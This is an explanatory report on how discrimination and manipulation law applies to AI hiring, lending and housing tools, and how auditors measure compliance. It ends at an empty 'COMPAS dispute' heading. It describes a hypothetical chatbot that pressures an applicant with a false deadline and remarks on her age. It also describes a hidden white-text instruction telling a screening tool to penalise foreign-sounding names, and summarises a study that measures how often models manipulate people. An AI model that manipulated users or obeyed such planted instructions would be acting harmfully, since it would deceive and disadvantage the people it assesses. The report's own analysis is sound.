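# Rules against discrimination and manipulation by AI systems, and how compliance is tested

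## What do protected characteristic, discrimination and manipulation mean?

Anti-discrimination laws forbid employers, lenders, landlords and public bodies from disadvantaging people because of traits such as race, sex, age or disability. Most of these laws are older than the artificial intelligence (AI) systems that now help these organisations make decisions, but they still apply. Some newer rules cover AI directly. For example, the European Union's AI Act prohibits systems that manipulate people, or that exploit a vulnerability due to age or disability, where significant harm results or is likely. Testing whether a system complies with either kind of rule requires measurements, such as how often a tool rejects women compared with men, or how much a conversation with a chatbot changes what people believe.

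Recruitment is a good example of where these concepts apply, because employers already use AI in hiring. In a survey by the Institute of Student Employers, 70% of employers expected to increase their use of AI and automation in hiring over the next five years. The figure appears in *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026), a short guide from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator.

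### One application

In an invented example, a woman of 52 who is changing careers applies for a trainee post at a large company. Her CV gives the year of her degree, her earlier jobs and their dates, and a four-year gap when she looked after her parents. Competition for such posts can be heavy. The ICO's *Key findings* from its inquiry into automated recruitment gives the example of a company that receives around 10,000 applications a year for 100 roles.

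According to the ICO, the employer's system typically searches the application for particular words, skills or qualifications, and then scores, ranks or filters it. People with high scores go on to an interview with the hiring manager. The system can reject people who score below a cut-off before any recruiter looks at their applications. For example, if the cut-off is 70 out of 100 and the applicant gets 64, the software rejects her because of how it converts a CV into a number.

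A person may have written the rules for that conversion, but the ICO's *Introduction* to the same inquiry explains that many tools work from correlations between different features of people. For example, a developer might give the tool past trainees' CVs and later performance ratings, and the tool would then give weight to whatever the better-rated trainees had in common. It could mark candidates down for a gap in employment without anyone having decided that it should. Some tools use material other than CVs. The ICO found employers scoring interview transcripts and evaluating the tone of candidates' speech to predict their personality types.

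Two organisations are usually involved in producing the score. The provider develops the tool and sells it under its own name, and the deployer is the employer that uses it. Both terms come from the EU's AI Act, which defines them in *Article 3*. An employer that builds a tool for its own use is both. The division matters for testing because the provider knows how the tool works, while the deployer knows who applied and what happened to them.

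A person may make a decision after seeing the score, but it is often unclear how much that decision adds. UK data protection law distinguishes tools that make decisions without meaningful human involvement from tools that only support a human decision-maker. During 2025 the ICO contacted 37 employers, most of which thought their tools were unlikely to be making decisions without such involvement. The ICO concluded that the tools at 16 of them probably were. Human involvement can change the outcome. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of gender bias on a real recruitment platform, compared candidate lists produced by recruiters searching by hand, by AI matching, and by a combination of the two. The recruiters' lists were fairer by gender than those from AI alone, and more human deliberation was associated with fairer outcomes. However, the study covered only one platform, and human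 recruiters also have a long record of discrimination.

### When the rejection is discrimination

A rejection can be harsh or mistaken without being discrimination in law. Discrimination law covers a limited set of traits, called protected characteristics. The set varies by country and statute. Britain's *Equality Act 2010* lists nine, including age, disability, race and sex.

Much unfair treatment falls outside these lists of protected characteristics. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, 2025) found that language models favour CVs they generated over CVs written by people or other models, even when the content is equally good. In its simulations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who submitted human-written CVs. Writing one's own CV is not a protected characteristic, but this bias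 could still fall under discrimination law if, for example, older applicants used such models less and the disadvantage therefore fell mainly on them.

Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. The tool would discriminate directly if it took ten points off because the applicant is a woman. The same CV from a man would then have scored 74 and passed. She does not need to find a real man with an identical CV, because the *Equality Act 2010* compares her treatment with how the employer "treats or would treat others". US law calls this disparate treatment. The Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025), a briefing for US legislators, describes it as intentional harm, which fits a prejudiced manager more easily than a score learnt from data.

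Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and the organisation cannot justify the rule. It can occur even if the tool does not use an applicant's sex. Suppose the tool takes ten points off for any career gap of more than a year. Men and women with gaps lose the same number of points, but if more women than men have stopped work to care for relatives, the rule excludes more women. In Britain the employer then has to show that the rule is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Very simple filters can also fall under this test. The ICO does not count an automatic yes-or-no question, such as whether the applicant holds a certain qualification, as a "decision" under data protection law, but the *Equality Act 2010* applies to any "provision, criterion or practice".

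The American name for indirect discrimination is disparate impact. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of an employer that requires stockroom workers to be at least six feet tall. The requirement excludes far more women than men, so the employer would have to show a good reason for it, such as workers needing to reach the shelves. Rejected applicants could still win by showing that step stools would meet that need.

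The future of the disparate-impact doctrine in the US is in dispute. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional. A proposal to rescind them has since gone to the White House, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Zheliabovskii (2026) points out in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* that the opinion does not change the statute, and workers can still sue for disparate impact.

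A proxy is a permitted piece of information, or a combination of them, that stands in for a protected characteristic. The applicant's CV does not state her age, but a tool can roughly estimate it from the year of her degree, and the career gap may be a clue to her sex. The tool can therefore sort people by age or sex without having received either.

A single rejection is weak evidence of any of this, so auditors look at many applications together. They usually start with the selection rate, the share of a group that receives the favourable outcome. US employment guidelines, as reproduced by the Department of Labor, define it as the proportion of applicants or candidates whom an employer hires, promotes or otherwise selects. For a screening tool, the favourable outcome is getting past the screen. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100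 men and 100 women apply, and 50 men and 40 women advance. The selection rates are 0.5 for men and 0.4 for women, so the women's impact ratio, which is their rate divided by the men's, is 0.8.

A bias audit is a structured check of whether a system's outcomes or errors differ between groups. New York City, which requires one for certain hiring tools, uses a narrower definition. The rules in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) require an independent auditor to calculate at least the selection or scoring rates and the impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these. The employer, not the vendor, must have the audit done. The city's audit law requires no particular action if the results are poor, although other anti-discrimination laws still apply. Voluntary audits seem to be uncommon, as only a few of the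 British employers that spoke to the ICO regularly reviewed their outcomes for bias.

### Three uses of the word manipulation

A system can manipulate the person who uses it. Suppose the applicant gets through the screen after all and discusses terms with the company's chatbot. It falsely tells her that the offer lapses in ten minutes and that people of her age rarely get another, and she accepts a lower salary than she had meant to ask for. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines manipulation as influence that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason. Rational persuasion, by contrast, offers facts and sound reasons and succeeds only if they withstand the person's scrutiny. The false deadline is a manipulative cue, meaning a recognisable tactic in a message. The remark about her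 age exploits a vulnerability, which the AI Act prohibits on a separate ground if its condition of significant harm is met.

An outsider can also make a system discriminate. A recruitment agency that sends candidates to the company might hide an instruction in its documents, in white text on a white page, telling the tool to mark down anyone with a foreign-sounding name. Neither the provider nor the deployer intended this, and the applicants it harms may never interact with the system. The closest definition in the AI Act is "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which covers use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. A tester can check for this weakness by attempting the attack and seeing whether different groups' scores diverge.

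An organisation can also manipulate an audit by choosing what the auditor sees. Suppose the 100 men and 100 women in the earlier example applied in two rounds. In spring, 30 of 50 men and 29 of 50 women advanced, an impact ratio of 0.97. In autumn, 20 of 50 men and 11 of 50 women did, a ratio of 0.55. The ratio for the whole year is 0.8. If the company hands over only the spring figures, the tool appears almost perfectly even, though every number in the audit is correct. Gerchick and colleagues report concerns about such "discrimination-hacking", in which data or models are selected because they give more flattering results. They compare it to researchers trying one analysis after another until a result looks significant. New York's rules leave some room for this. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection does not specify which historical data an audit must cover, though an audit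 that leaves out a period or a region should explain why.

In these examples, only the chatbot manipulates anyone by Akbulut and colleagues' definition. The agency's hidden instruction is misuse that leads to discrimination. The spring figures are selective evidence about discrimination, and the choice of which figures to give the auditor doesn't change how the tool treats applicants.

### Two kinds of comparison

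An auditor who tests the screening tool for discrimination compares either selection rates between groups or scores between matched cases. In the second method, called a paired test, the auditor submits the applicant's CV once under a woman's name and once under a man's, changes nothing else, and compares the scores. This method suits software well because a tool can score the same CV again without the first attempt affecting the second, and if scores vary by chance, the auditor can repeat the test and average them.

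The two methods detect different problems. If the tool deducts ten points for a career gap, both copies of the CV lose ten points, so the paired test shows no difference and the effect on women appears only in the selection rates. However, a difference in a well-made paired test points to the name as the cause, which cannot be inferred from selection rates alone.

Manipulation concerns how a person was influenced, but once the applicant has talked to the chatbot and accepted the lower salary, no one can observe what she would otherwise have asked for. Her change of mind proves little by itself, since she might also have changed it after reading a leaflet about pay. Researchers therefore compare people who use the system with a control group who do not. In the nine studies by Akbulut and colleagues, with 10,101 participants in total, people first rated their belief about a topic on a scale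 from 0 to 100. Some then discussed it with a language model, while the control group read static information cards. Afterwards everyone gave a final view and did tasks that tested whether they would act on it. Both the cards and the model favoured one side, so a difference between the groups is less likely to come merely from one-sided information.

Such an experiment measures an average effect, so it cannot establish that the model manipulated any particular participant. It also does not show how the model changed people's minds, which it may have done with good arguments. Akbulut and colleagues therefore call their measure of changed beliefs and behaviour "persuasive efficacy", and separately count how often the model uses manipulative cues, which they call its "propensity". They consider an attempt at manipulation a harm even when it fails, because it disregards the person's autonomy.

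Discrimination and manipulation can occur separately. A chatbot that gives every applicant the same false deadline, with the same effect, manipulates them without treating any group worse. A tool that openly rejects everyone over 50 discriminates, but it doesn't deceive anyone. Discrimination and manipulation can both be involved when a system influences some groups more harmfully than others. Testing for this requires comparing the groups with each other and comparing each group's results with and without the influence. Suppose that 30% of applicants under 50 accept a low salary offer from a chatbot that pressures them, compared with 45% of older applicants. If 25% of each group would have accepted without the pressure, then the pressure raised acceptance by 5 percentage points in the younger group and 20 in the older group. But if 40% of the older group would have accepted anyway, the pressure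 raised acceptance by 5 points in both groups, and the 15-point gap between them has some other cause. Researchers need a control group within each age group to tell these cases apart.

Akbulut and colleagues found significant differences in effects between participants in the US, the UK and India, and they caution that results from one region may not hold in another. Samples from different countries differ in many ways, so the finding does not isolate the influence of any protected characteristic. It is still a reason to report results by group, since an average over mostly young participants could hide a much larger effect on people of the applicant's age.

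## Which characteristics are protected, and what must an AI system not do with them?

Which characteristics are protected depends on the country and, in the EU and the US, also on whether an organisation is hiring, lending or renting out a home. A tool that gives people lower scores because of their age may therefore be illegal in one sector but legal in another.

### What the lists include and leave out

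Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights has the broadest list, and it is open-ended because it forbids discrimination on any ground "such as" those it names. However, the Charter mainly binds EU institutions, and member states when they implement EU law. Private employers and lenders usually fall under national laws that implement four EU equality directives, which protect fewer traits.

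Britain's *Equality Act 2010* applies one list of nine characteristics to most sectors, while US federal law has a different list for each. In employment, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, and separate statutes add age, disability and genetic information. Lending is covered by the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the detailed rules under that Act, and its *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) quotes the Act's list in full. The Fair Housing Act has another list, which the Department of Housing and Urban Development, HUD (2026), sets out in a proposed rule.

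In the table, a dash means that the text does not list the trait. Courts may still protect it through another one.

| Characteristic | EU Charter, Article 21 | EU equality directives | UK *Equality Act 2010* | US employment statutes | US credit (ECOA) | US housing (Fair Housing Act) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race or ethnic origin | Yes | Work, education, social protection, goods and services | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
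| Nationality or national origin | Nationality, within the scope of the EU treaties | – | Yes, as part of race | National origin | National origin | National origin |
| Sex | Yes | Work, goods and services | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pregnancy and maternity | – | As part of sex | Yes | As part of sex | – | Pregnancy, as part of familial status |
| Gender reassignment | – | As part of sex | Yes | As part of sex | – | – |
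| Sexual orientation | Yes | Work | Yes | As part of sex | – | – |
| Religion or belief | Yes | Work | Yes | Religion | Religion | Religion |
| Disability | Yes | Work | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Age | Yes | Work | Yes | From 40 | Yes, if old enough to sign a contract | – |
| Marital or family status | – | – | Marriage and civil partnership, at work | – | Marital status | Families with children |
| Genetic data | Yes | – | – | Yes | – | – |
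| Language | Yes | – | – | – | – | – |
| Political opinion | Yes | – | – | – | – | – |
| Social origin, property or birth | Yes | – | – | – | – | – |
| Income from public assistance | – | – | – | – | Yes | – |

A US lender whose model marks down applicants for being 70 can be held liable under ECOA, but a landlord does not breach the Fair Housing Act by using a screening tool that does the same. ECOA does not list disability, although it does protect people whose income comes from public assistance, which can include disability benefits. In the EU, the directives protect religion at work but not in shops or insurance, where protection depends on national law.

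Treating people differently because of an unlisted trait can still lead to a discrimination claim if it mainly affects people who share a listed one. For example, neither British nor US federal law lists language. But if a tool that scores recorded interviews gives lower scores to people with foreign accents, it may mainly affect people of particular national origins, who could bring a claim on that ground.

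The law sometimes allows the use of a protected trait, usually age. In Britain, the *Equality Act 2010* lets an employer justify even direct age discrimination if it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. The Act does not offer this defence for direct discrimination by race or sex. US credit rules let a statistically sound scoring system use age as a predictor, provided that age does not count against applicants aged 62 or over.

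### Three duties

Laws can prohibit an organisation that uses an AI tool from using a protected characteristic or producing disparities it cannot justify, and can require it to test for such disparities. Some laws impose only one of these duties, and an organisation can comply with one while breaching another.

The duty not to use the characteristic corresponds to the ban on direct discrimination. It also covers some proxies, but how many depends on whether intention matters under the law. In Britain it generally does not. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council let people over the state pension age swim free. The pension age was then 60 for women and 65 for men, so a 61-year-old man had to pay while his wife, also 61, got in free. The council meant only to help pensioners, but the House of Lords held that it had discriminated directly, because pension age corresponded exactly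 to sex.

In the US, under the CFPB's new commentary, as quoted in the National Consumer Law Center's article *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, a neutral criterion breaches ECOA only if it works as a proxy "designed or applied with the intention" of helping or harming people because of a protected characteristic. A lender that chooses postcodes in order to exclude Black applicants is still liable, but a lender whose model has learnt to give weight to postcodes, without anyone wanting that result, would not be.

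A harder case is a lender that discovers the disparity and keeps the model anyway. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case about hiring preferences for veterans, the Supreme Court held that foreseeing a disparity is not the same as intending it. If courts applied that standard to credit models, knowing about the disparity would not be enough to make the lender liable.

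The duty not to produce unjustified disparities corresponds to indirect discrimination, and here intention is irrelevant.

Duties to test are newer and less common. New York City's audit law and the EU's AI Act both impose them. Liability for disparities gives organisations a reason to test even where no rule requires it. In 1996, Congress amended ECOA to give lenders incentives to test themselves and correct any problems they found.

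### The steps of an indirect discrimination claim

The disparate-impact doctrine began with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). A power company required a high school diploma and passing scores on general aptitude tests for its better jobs. These requirements excluded Black workers at a much higher rate than white workers, and the company had not shown that either requirement was related to job performance. The Supreme Court held that this violated Title VII regardless of the company's intent. Congress wrote the doctrine into the statute in 1991 (summarized by the law firm Greenberg Traurig in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability*).

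A Title VII claim has three steps, and the burden of proof shifts between the parties. For example, 200 men and 200 women might apply through the hypothetical screening tool that deducts ten points for a career gap of more than a year.

1. **The claimant shows that a particular practice causes a disparity.** The tool advances 100 men and 70 women, an impact ratio of 0.7. That does not identify the cause, so the claimant's expert scores the same applications again without the deduction. Now 104 men and 96 women advance, a ratio of 0.92, which suggests that the deduction accounts for most of the disparity.
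2. **The employer justifies the practice.** It has to show that the deduction is job-related and consistent with business necessity. It might produce records showing that trainees with long gaps took longer to qualify. If it has no such evidence, it loses at this point.
3. **The claimant offers a less discriminatory alternative.** Suppose that deducting points only for gaps in the past year predicts the time to qualify equally well, and that 102 men and 92 women would then advance. If the employer refuses to adopt this alternative, the claimant wins despite the justification.

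Under European law, once a claimant has established facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must show that the practice serves a legitimate aim and that the means are appropriate and necessary or, under British law, that the means are proportionate. As under Title VII, courts consider alternatives, because a practice is hardly necessary if a less harmful one would work as well. But the employer bears more of the burden in Europe, since under Title VII the claimant has to propose the alternative.

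Until July 2026, the commentary on ECOA contained a comparable test for credit. According to the National Consumer Law Center, it allowed a practice with a disproportionate effect only if the lender had a legitimate business reason for it and no practice with a smaller disparity could reasonably serve that purpose equally well.

The Supreme Court confirmed in *Inclusive Communities* (2015) that the Fair Housing Act also covers disparate impact, but it required claimants who rely on a statistical disparity to identify the policy that caused it. This is difficult with a model that combines hundreds of features, since no single one may be responsible. However, a model can score the same applications repeatedly with one feature changed, a test nobody can run on a human manager. A claimant needs access to the model to do this, and usually gets it only after a lawsuit has begun.

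### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act adds duties to test, but for most systems they do not yet apply. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and the changes are included in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act. According to Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, the changes entered into force on 27 July, six days before the main requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to start. Those requirements now start on 2 December 2027. For AI in products that need outside safety checks under other EU laws, such as some medical devices and lifts, the date is 2 August 2028.

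Stand-alone high-risk systems include tools for filtering job applications, assessing creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance, deciding school and university admissions, and judging eligibility for public benefits. A provider can claim an exemption by arguing that its tool performs only a narrow procedural task and poses no significant risk, but it must document that assessment. The exemption never covers systems that profile people, so most tools that rank candidates probably cannot use it.

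Article 10 requires the provider to examine its training, validation and testing data for biases that are likely to harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and to take measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. Article 4a lets providers process sensitive data for this purpose under strict conditions. The data must also be sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used. Because Article 10 mentions fundamental rights as well as prohibited discrimination, it arguably covers traits such as social origin, which the Charter protects but the directives omit.

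Article 9 requires the provider to test the system before selling it, using metrics and thresholds the provider has already defined. The Act does not specify the metrics and sets no figure comparable to the US four-fifths rule, which treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. But committing to a metric in advance makes it harder to pick a flattering one later. The technical documentation must include the metrics used for potentially discriminatory impacts, the system's accuracy for specific groups, and dated and signed test reports.

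A system already on the market by December 2027 comes under these duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards, so many tools will be exempt for some time. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but there is no final deadline for private employers and lenders, so a company could keep using an unchanged CV-screening tool indefinitely. National equality law still applies to that tool, and the postponement does not affect a rejected applicant's right to bring a claim.

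Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(g) has banned systems that categorise individuals from biometric data, such as images of their faces, to infer their race, political views, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban does not cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets, and it has an exception for law enforcement.

The ban does not cover sex, age or disability, so a system that estimates age from a face is classed as high-risk instead. The ban also applies only to biometric data, so it does not cover a company that guesses ethnicity from surnames. That company would still discriminate directly if it treated people worse because of the guess.

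### The US federal retreat from disparate impact

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), which makes it US policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The order directs federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, review pending ones, and reconsider existing court settlements that rest on this type of liability. It also directs the Attorney General to consider whether federal law overrides state laws that impose it. An executive order cannot amend a statute, so this one mainly affects what agencies enforce and what their regulations contain.

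Several agencies have since acted on it. The National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* reports that on 9 December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI, which bars discrimination in federally funded programmes. In January 2026, HUD proposed to repeal its disparate-impact regulations for housing. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations* (2026) explains that the repeal would leave the courts to develop the standards. In June, the Office of Legal Counsel issued its opinion against the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's guidelines on employment.

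The CFPB has also removed disparate impact from its rules on credit. Regulation B, which implements ECOA, had recognised an "effects test" since 1977, but from 21 July 2026 it provides that the Act does not apply one. The CFPB adopted the proposal unchanged after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed.

The CFPB's main argument rests on the wording of ECOA, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other traits. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court held that a discrimination law covers disparate impact when its text refers to the consequences of actions and not only to the actor's mindset, and when this reading fits the law's purpose. The CFPB reads ECOA's wording as a ban on treating people differently, and found no language about effects anywhere in the Act.

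Opponents answered that the Supreme Court had used the phrase "on the basis of" when describing disparate impact in *Griggs*. They also pointed out that ECOA requires courts to consider whether a violation was intentional when setting punitive damages, which would make little sense if every violation were intentional. A 1976 Senate report stated that courts could look at the effects of a lender's practices. Supporters of the change replied that Congress had enacted the key wording two years before that report, and that a committee report is not law.

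The Supreme Court has not decided whether ECOA covers disparate impact. According to commenters, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, has held that it does, and two other federal appeals courts have assumed so without deciding. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), courts interpret statutes themselves rather than defer to an agency's reading. A borrower can therefore still bring a disparate-impact claim under ECOA, but has to persuade the court that the CFPB's reading is wrong.

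Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance filed one in Washington, DC. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the other on 29 October 2026.

In the meantime, the consequences depend on the type of loan. Mortgage applicants can still rely on the Fair Housing Act, because *Inclusive Communities* rests on the statute, not on HUD's regulations. Applicants for credit cards, car loans and business loans must rely mainly on state law instead. One commenter expected banks to keep most of their compliance programmes because states and private claimants could still challenge disparities.

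### State laws

Colorado came closest to a general duty to prevent discrimination by AI. Its 2024 law, SB 24-205, would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, including unlawful disparities that nobody intended. The duty never took effect, because the legislature postponed the law and the governor then signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. According to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the campaign group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the replacement removed the duty of care, risk management programmes, impact assessments and reports to the state's attorney general.

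By then the company xAI had sued to block the original law, arguing in part that the law's discrimination provisions violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. The Justice Department moved to intervene in the case.

The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) describes it as a transparency law. Deployers must tell people when they use automated technology in decisions such as those about jobs, loans and housing. If the outcome is unfavourable, the deployer must explain the technology's part in the decision and offer human review. The law also confirms that Colorado's existing discrimination statutes apply to such decisions, and it divides liability between developers and deployers according to fault. Colorado therefore still prohibits discrimination in these decisions, but it no longer imposes a separate duty to look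 for it.

Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class. A disparate impact alone is not enough to prove that intent. Since the same date, the Illinois Human Rights Act has barred employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating in decisions such as hiring and promotion, and from using postal codes as a proxy for protected classes. A hiring model with an unintended and unjustified racial disparity could therefore break the Illinois rule but comply with the Texas one, although a Texas employer would still be subject to Title VII.

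California's employment regulations on automated decision systems, in force since October 2025, give employers an incentive to test for bias but do not require it. Evidence of testing, or the lack of it, is relevant when someone brings or defends a discrimination claim, and employers must keep the relevant records for four years. Separate privacy rules, which apply from January 2027, let people opt out of technology that substantially replaces human decision-making, unless the business offers an appeal to a human reviewer.

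Connecticut's data privacy act forbids businesses from processing personal data in ways that violate anti-discrimination laws. A 2025 amendment also requires businesses to do an impact assessment when they profile consumers to make significant decisions about them.

New Jersey has the most detailed rule on disparate impact. The state adopted it on 15 December 2025, and it covers employment, housing, lending, public accommodations and contracting. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) reports on a lawsuit that the mortgage industry's trade group filed against the rule in September 2026. According to the complaint, a claimant can rely on national, state or census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants, and need not show that the gap is large or statistically significant. In housing and home lending, the business must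 also prove that no less discriminatory alternative exists. These claims come from an opponent of the rule, and no court had ruled on them when the suit was reported.

Other states have also signalled that they will continue to enforce their laws. Smith (2026) reports in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* that fourteen attorneys general issued guidance to this effect on 17 September 2026. The guidance covers housing, lending, employment, education and healthcare.

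### The argument over liability without intent

The case for such liability is particularly strong for AI. A claimant rejected by a manager can look for remarks or emails that reveal a motive, but there may be no motive to find when a model has learnt from past performance ratings to mark down career gaps. If the law requires intent, the women this model excludes have no claim, even if the reason for marking them down is weak. Many opponents of the CFPB's change made this point, citing automated credit models as an example of where intent is hardest to prove.

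Supporters also stress that the doctrine does not require equal outcomes. It removes barriers that serve no sufficient purpose, such as the diploma requirement in *Griggs*. An organisation with good evidence for its practice can keep it unless a less harmful one would serve the same purpose.

The main objection is that the doctrine in practice pushes organisations to balance groups by number. Suppose a lender approves 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants. It could pay for a study to justify its criteria, without knowing whether a court would accept it. Adjusting the criteria until the approval rates match would be cheaper and would leave no disparity to sue over. But a lender that does this because of race may be discriminating directly, which ECOA forbids. According to the executive order, disparate-impact liability "all but requires" this kind of racial balancing.

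The conflict arose in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city of New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better than minority candidates and it feared a disparate-impact claim. The Supreme Court held that this was itself racial discrimination, because the city lacked a strong basis in evidence that it would have been liable for disparate impact had it used the results.

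The strength of the objection depends on the details of the test. The executive order describes a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever outcomes differ, but under the federal standard a claimant has to identify the policy responsible and the defendant can justify it. The objection is stronger against a rule like New Jersey's as the mortgage bankers describe it. If small gaps in census data are enough to start a case and the lender has to prove that no better alternative exists, it is safer for the lender to equalize outcomes across groups. Opponents of the CFPB's change noted that the agency had given no examples of lenders doing this.

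They also argued that credit differs from hiring because applicants do not compete for a fixed number of loans. A lender that finds a better predictor of repayment can approve more Black applicants without rejecting more white ones. An employer filling 100 interview places cannot invite more Black applicants without turning away more of the others, so the objection seems stronger for recruitment tools than for credit models.

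AI may make the conflict easier to avoid. A developer can train many versions of a model, compare their accuracy and disparities, and choose one that is as accurate as the others but has a smaller gap between groups. The chosen model applies the same criteria to everyone. But the developer used information about race to select it, and US courts have not settled whether that alone counts as treating people differently by race.

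Evidence on whether the doctrine works is thin. Rouzer, writing for an organisation that represents the plaintiffs, cites a New York finding that in 2023 applicants of colour were still refused mortgages more often than white applicants with similar credit scores, incomes and loan sizes. That suggests a continuing problem, but the regulation in force had recognised the effects test for more than 40 years, and no one can observe how large the gap would have been without the test. One commenter told the CFPB that there is no clear evidence that disparate-impact liability improves access to credit, and cited data suggesting that it makes access worse. Neither piece of evidence isolates the effect of the law. Doing so would require comparing similar lenders with and without the liability, which the differences that have emerged between states since 2026 may make possible.

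## How is a ban on discrimination turned into a measurement?

Discrimination laws forbid unjustified disadvantage, but they rarely specify how to measure it. An auditor therefore has to choose what to count, how large a gap matters, and how many applicants are enough to judge it. These choices can decide the result, because common measures can lead to different conclusions about the same tool and applicants.

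### Four measures of fairness

A hypothetical employer receives 1,000 applications from group A and 1,000 from group B. The base rates differ, with 500 qualified applicants in group A and 300 in group B. The employer's tool selects 80% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the unqualified ones in both groups. It therefore selects 500 people from group A (400 qualified, 100 unqualified) and 380 from group B (240 qualified, 140 unqualified).

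| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | selected ÷ all applicants | 50% | 38% |
| True positive rate (TPR) | qualified and selected ÷ all qualified | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | unqualified and selected ÷ all unqualified | 20% | 20% |
| Precision, or positive predictive value (PPV) | qualified and selected ÷ all selected | 80% | 63% |

Selection-rate parity means that the tool selects the same share of each group. This tool does not, since its impact ratio is 0.38 ÷ 0.50 = 0.76. Equal error rates mean that the TPR and the FPR are the same in both groups. The tool meets this measure, because group membership does not change the chance of selection for qualified applicants or for unqualified ones. Equal precision means that the selected applicants are equally likely to be qualified in both groups. The tool fails this measure, because 37%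 of the people it selects from group B are unqualified, compared with 20% from group A.

Calibration applies to tools that give scores. A score is calibrated between groups if the same score implies the same chance of being qualified:

P(qualified | score = s, group A) = P(qualified | score = s, group B), for every score s

A calibrated score can still have different precision for different groups above a cut-off, as Chouldechova (2017) points out in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. Suppose that in both groups, 60% of people who score 70 to 84 are qualified, as are 90% of those who score 85 or more, and that the cut-off is 70. If half of group A's selected applicants score 85 or more, 75% of its selected applicants are qualified. If only a fifth of group B's do, the figure is 66%.

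### Why equal errors and equal precision conflict

Because the base rates differ in this example, no adjustment to the tool could equalise precision while keeping the error rates equal and above zero. Chouldechova showed this with a short identity.

Take a group of N applicants with base rate p. The tool selects N × p × TPR qualified people and N × (1 − p) × FPR unqualified people. Precision is the qualified share of everyone selected, so the ratio of unqualified to qualified people among them is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Writing that ratio in both ways gives:

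[(1 − p) × FPR] / [p × TPR] = (1 − PPV) / PPV

Rearranging gives the identity:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

For group A this is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, and for group B it is 0.43 × 0.58 × 0.8 ≈ 0.2.

If the two groups had the same precision and the same TPR, the second and third terms would be the same for both. The term p/(1 − p) would still be 1 for group A and 0.43 for group B, so the FPRs would have to differ. With precision and TPR both at 80%, the FPR would be 20% for group A and 8.6% for group B.

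The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal, or if the tool never selects an unqualified person, because the FPR is then zero in both groups. It also disappears if the tool selects no qualified people. Real tools select some unqualified people and reject some qualified ones, and base rates are seldom exactly equal, although a small difference between them forces only a small difference in error rates.

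Equalising one measure across groups can make another much worse. The employer could raise the cut-off for group B until the tool selects 200 qualified and 50 unqualified people. Precision would then be 80% in both groups, but the impact ratio would fall to 0.5. The tool would also reject a third of group B's qualified applicants, compared with a fifth of group A's. If the employer instead lowered the cut-off until the tool selected 270 qualified and 230 unqualified people from group B, the selection rates would be equal, but only 54% of those selected from group B would be qualified.

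### The COMPAS dispute

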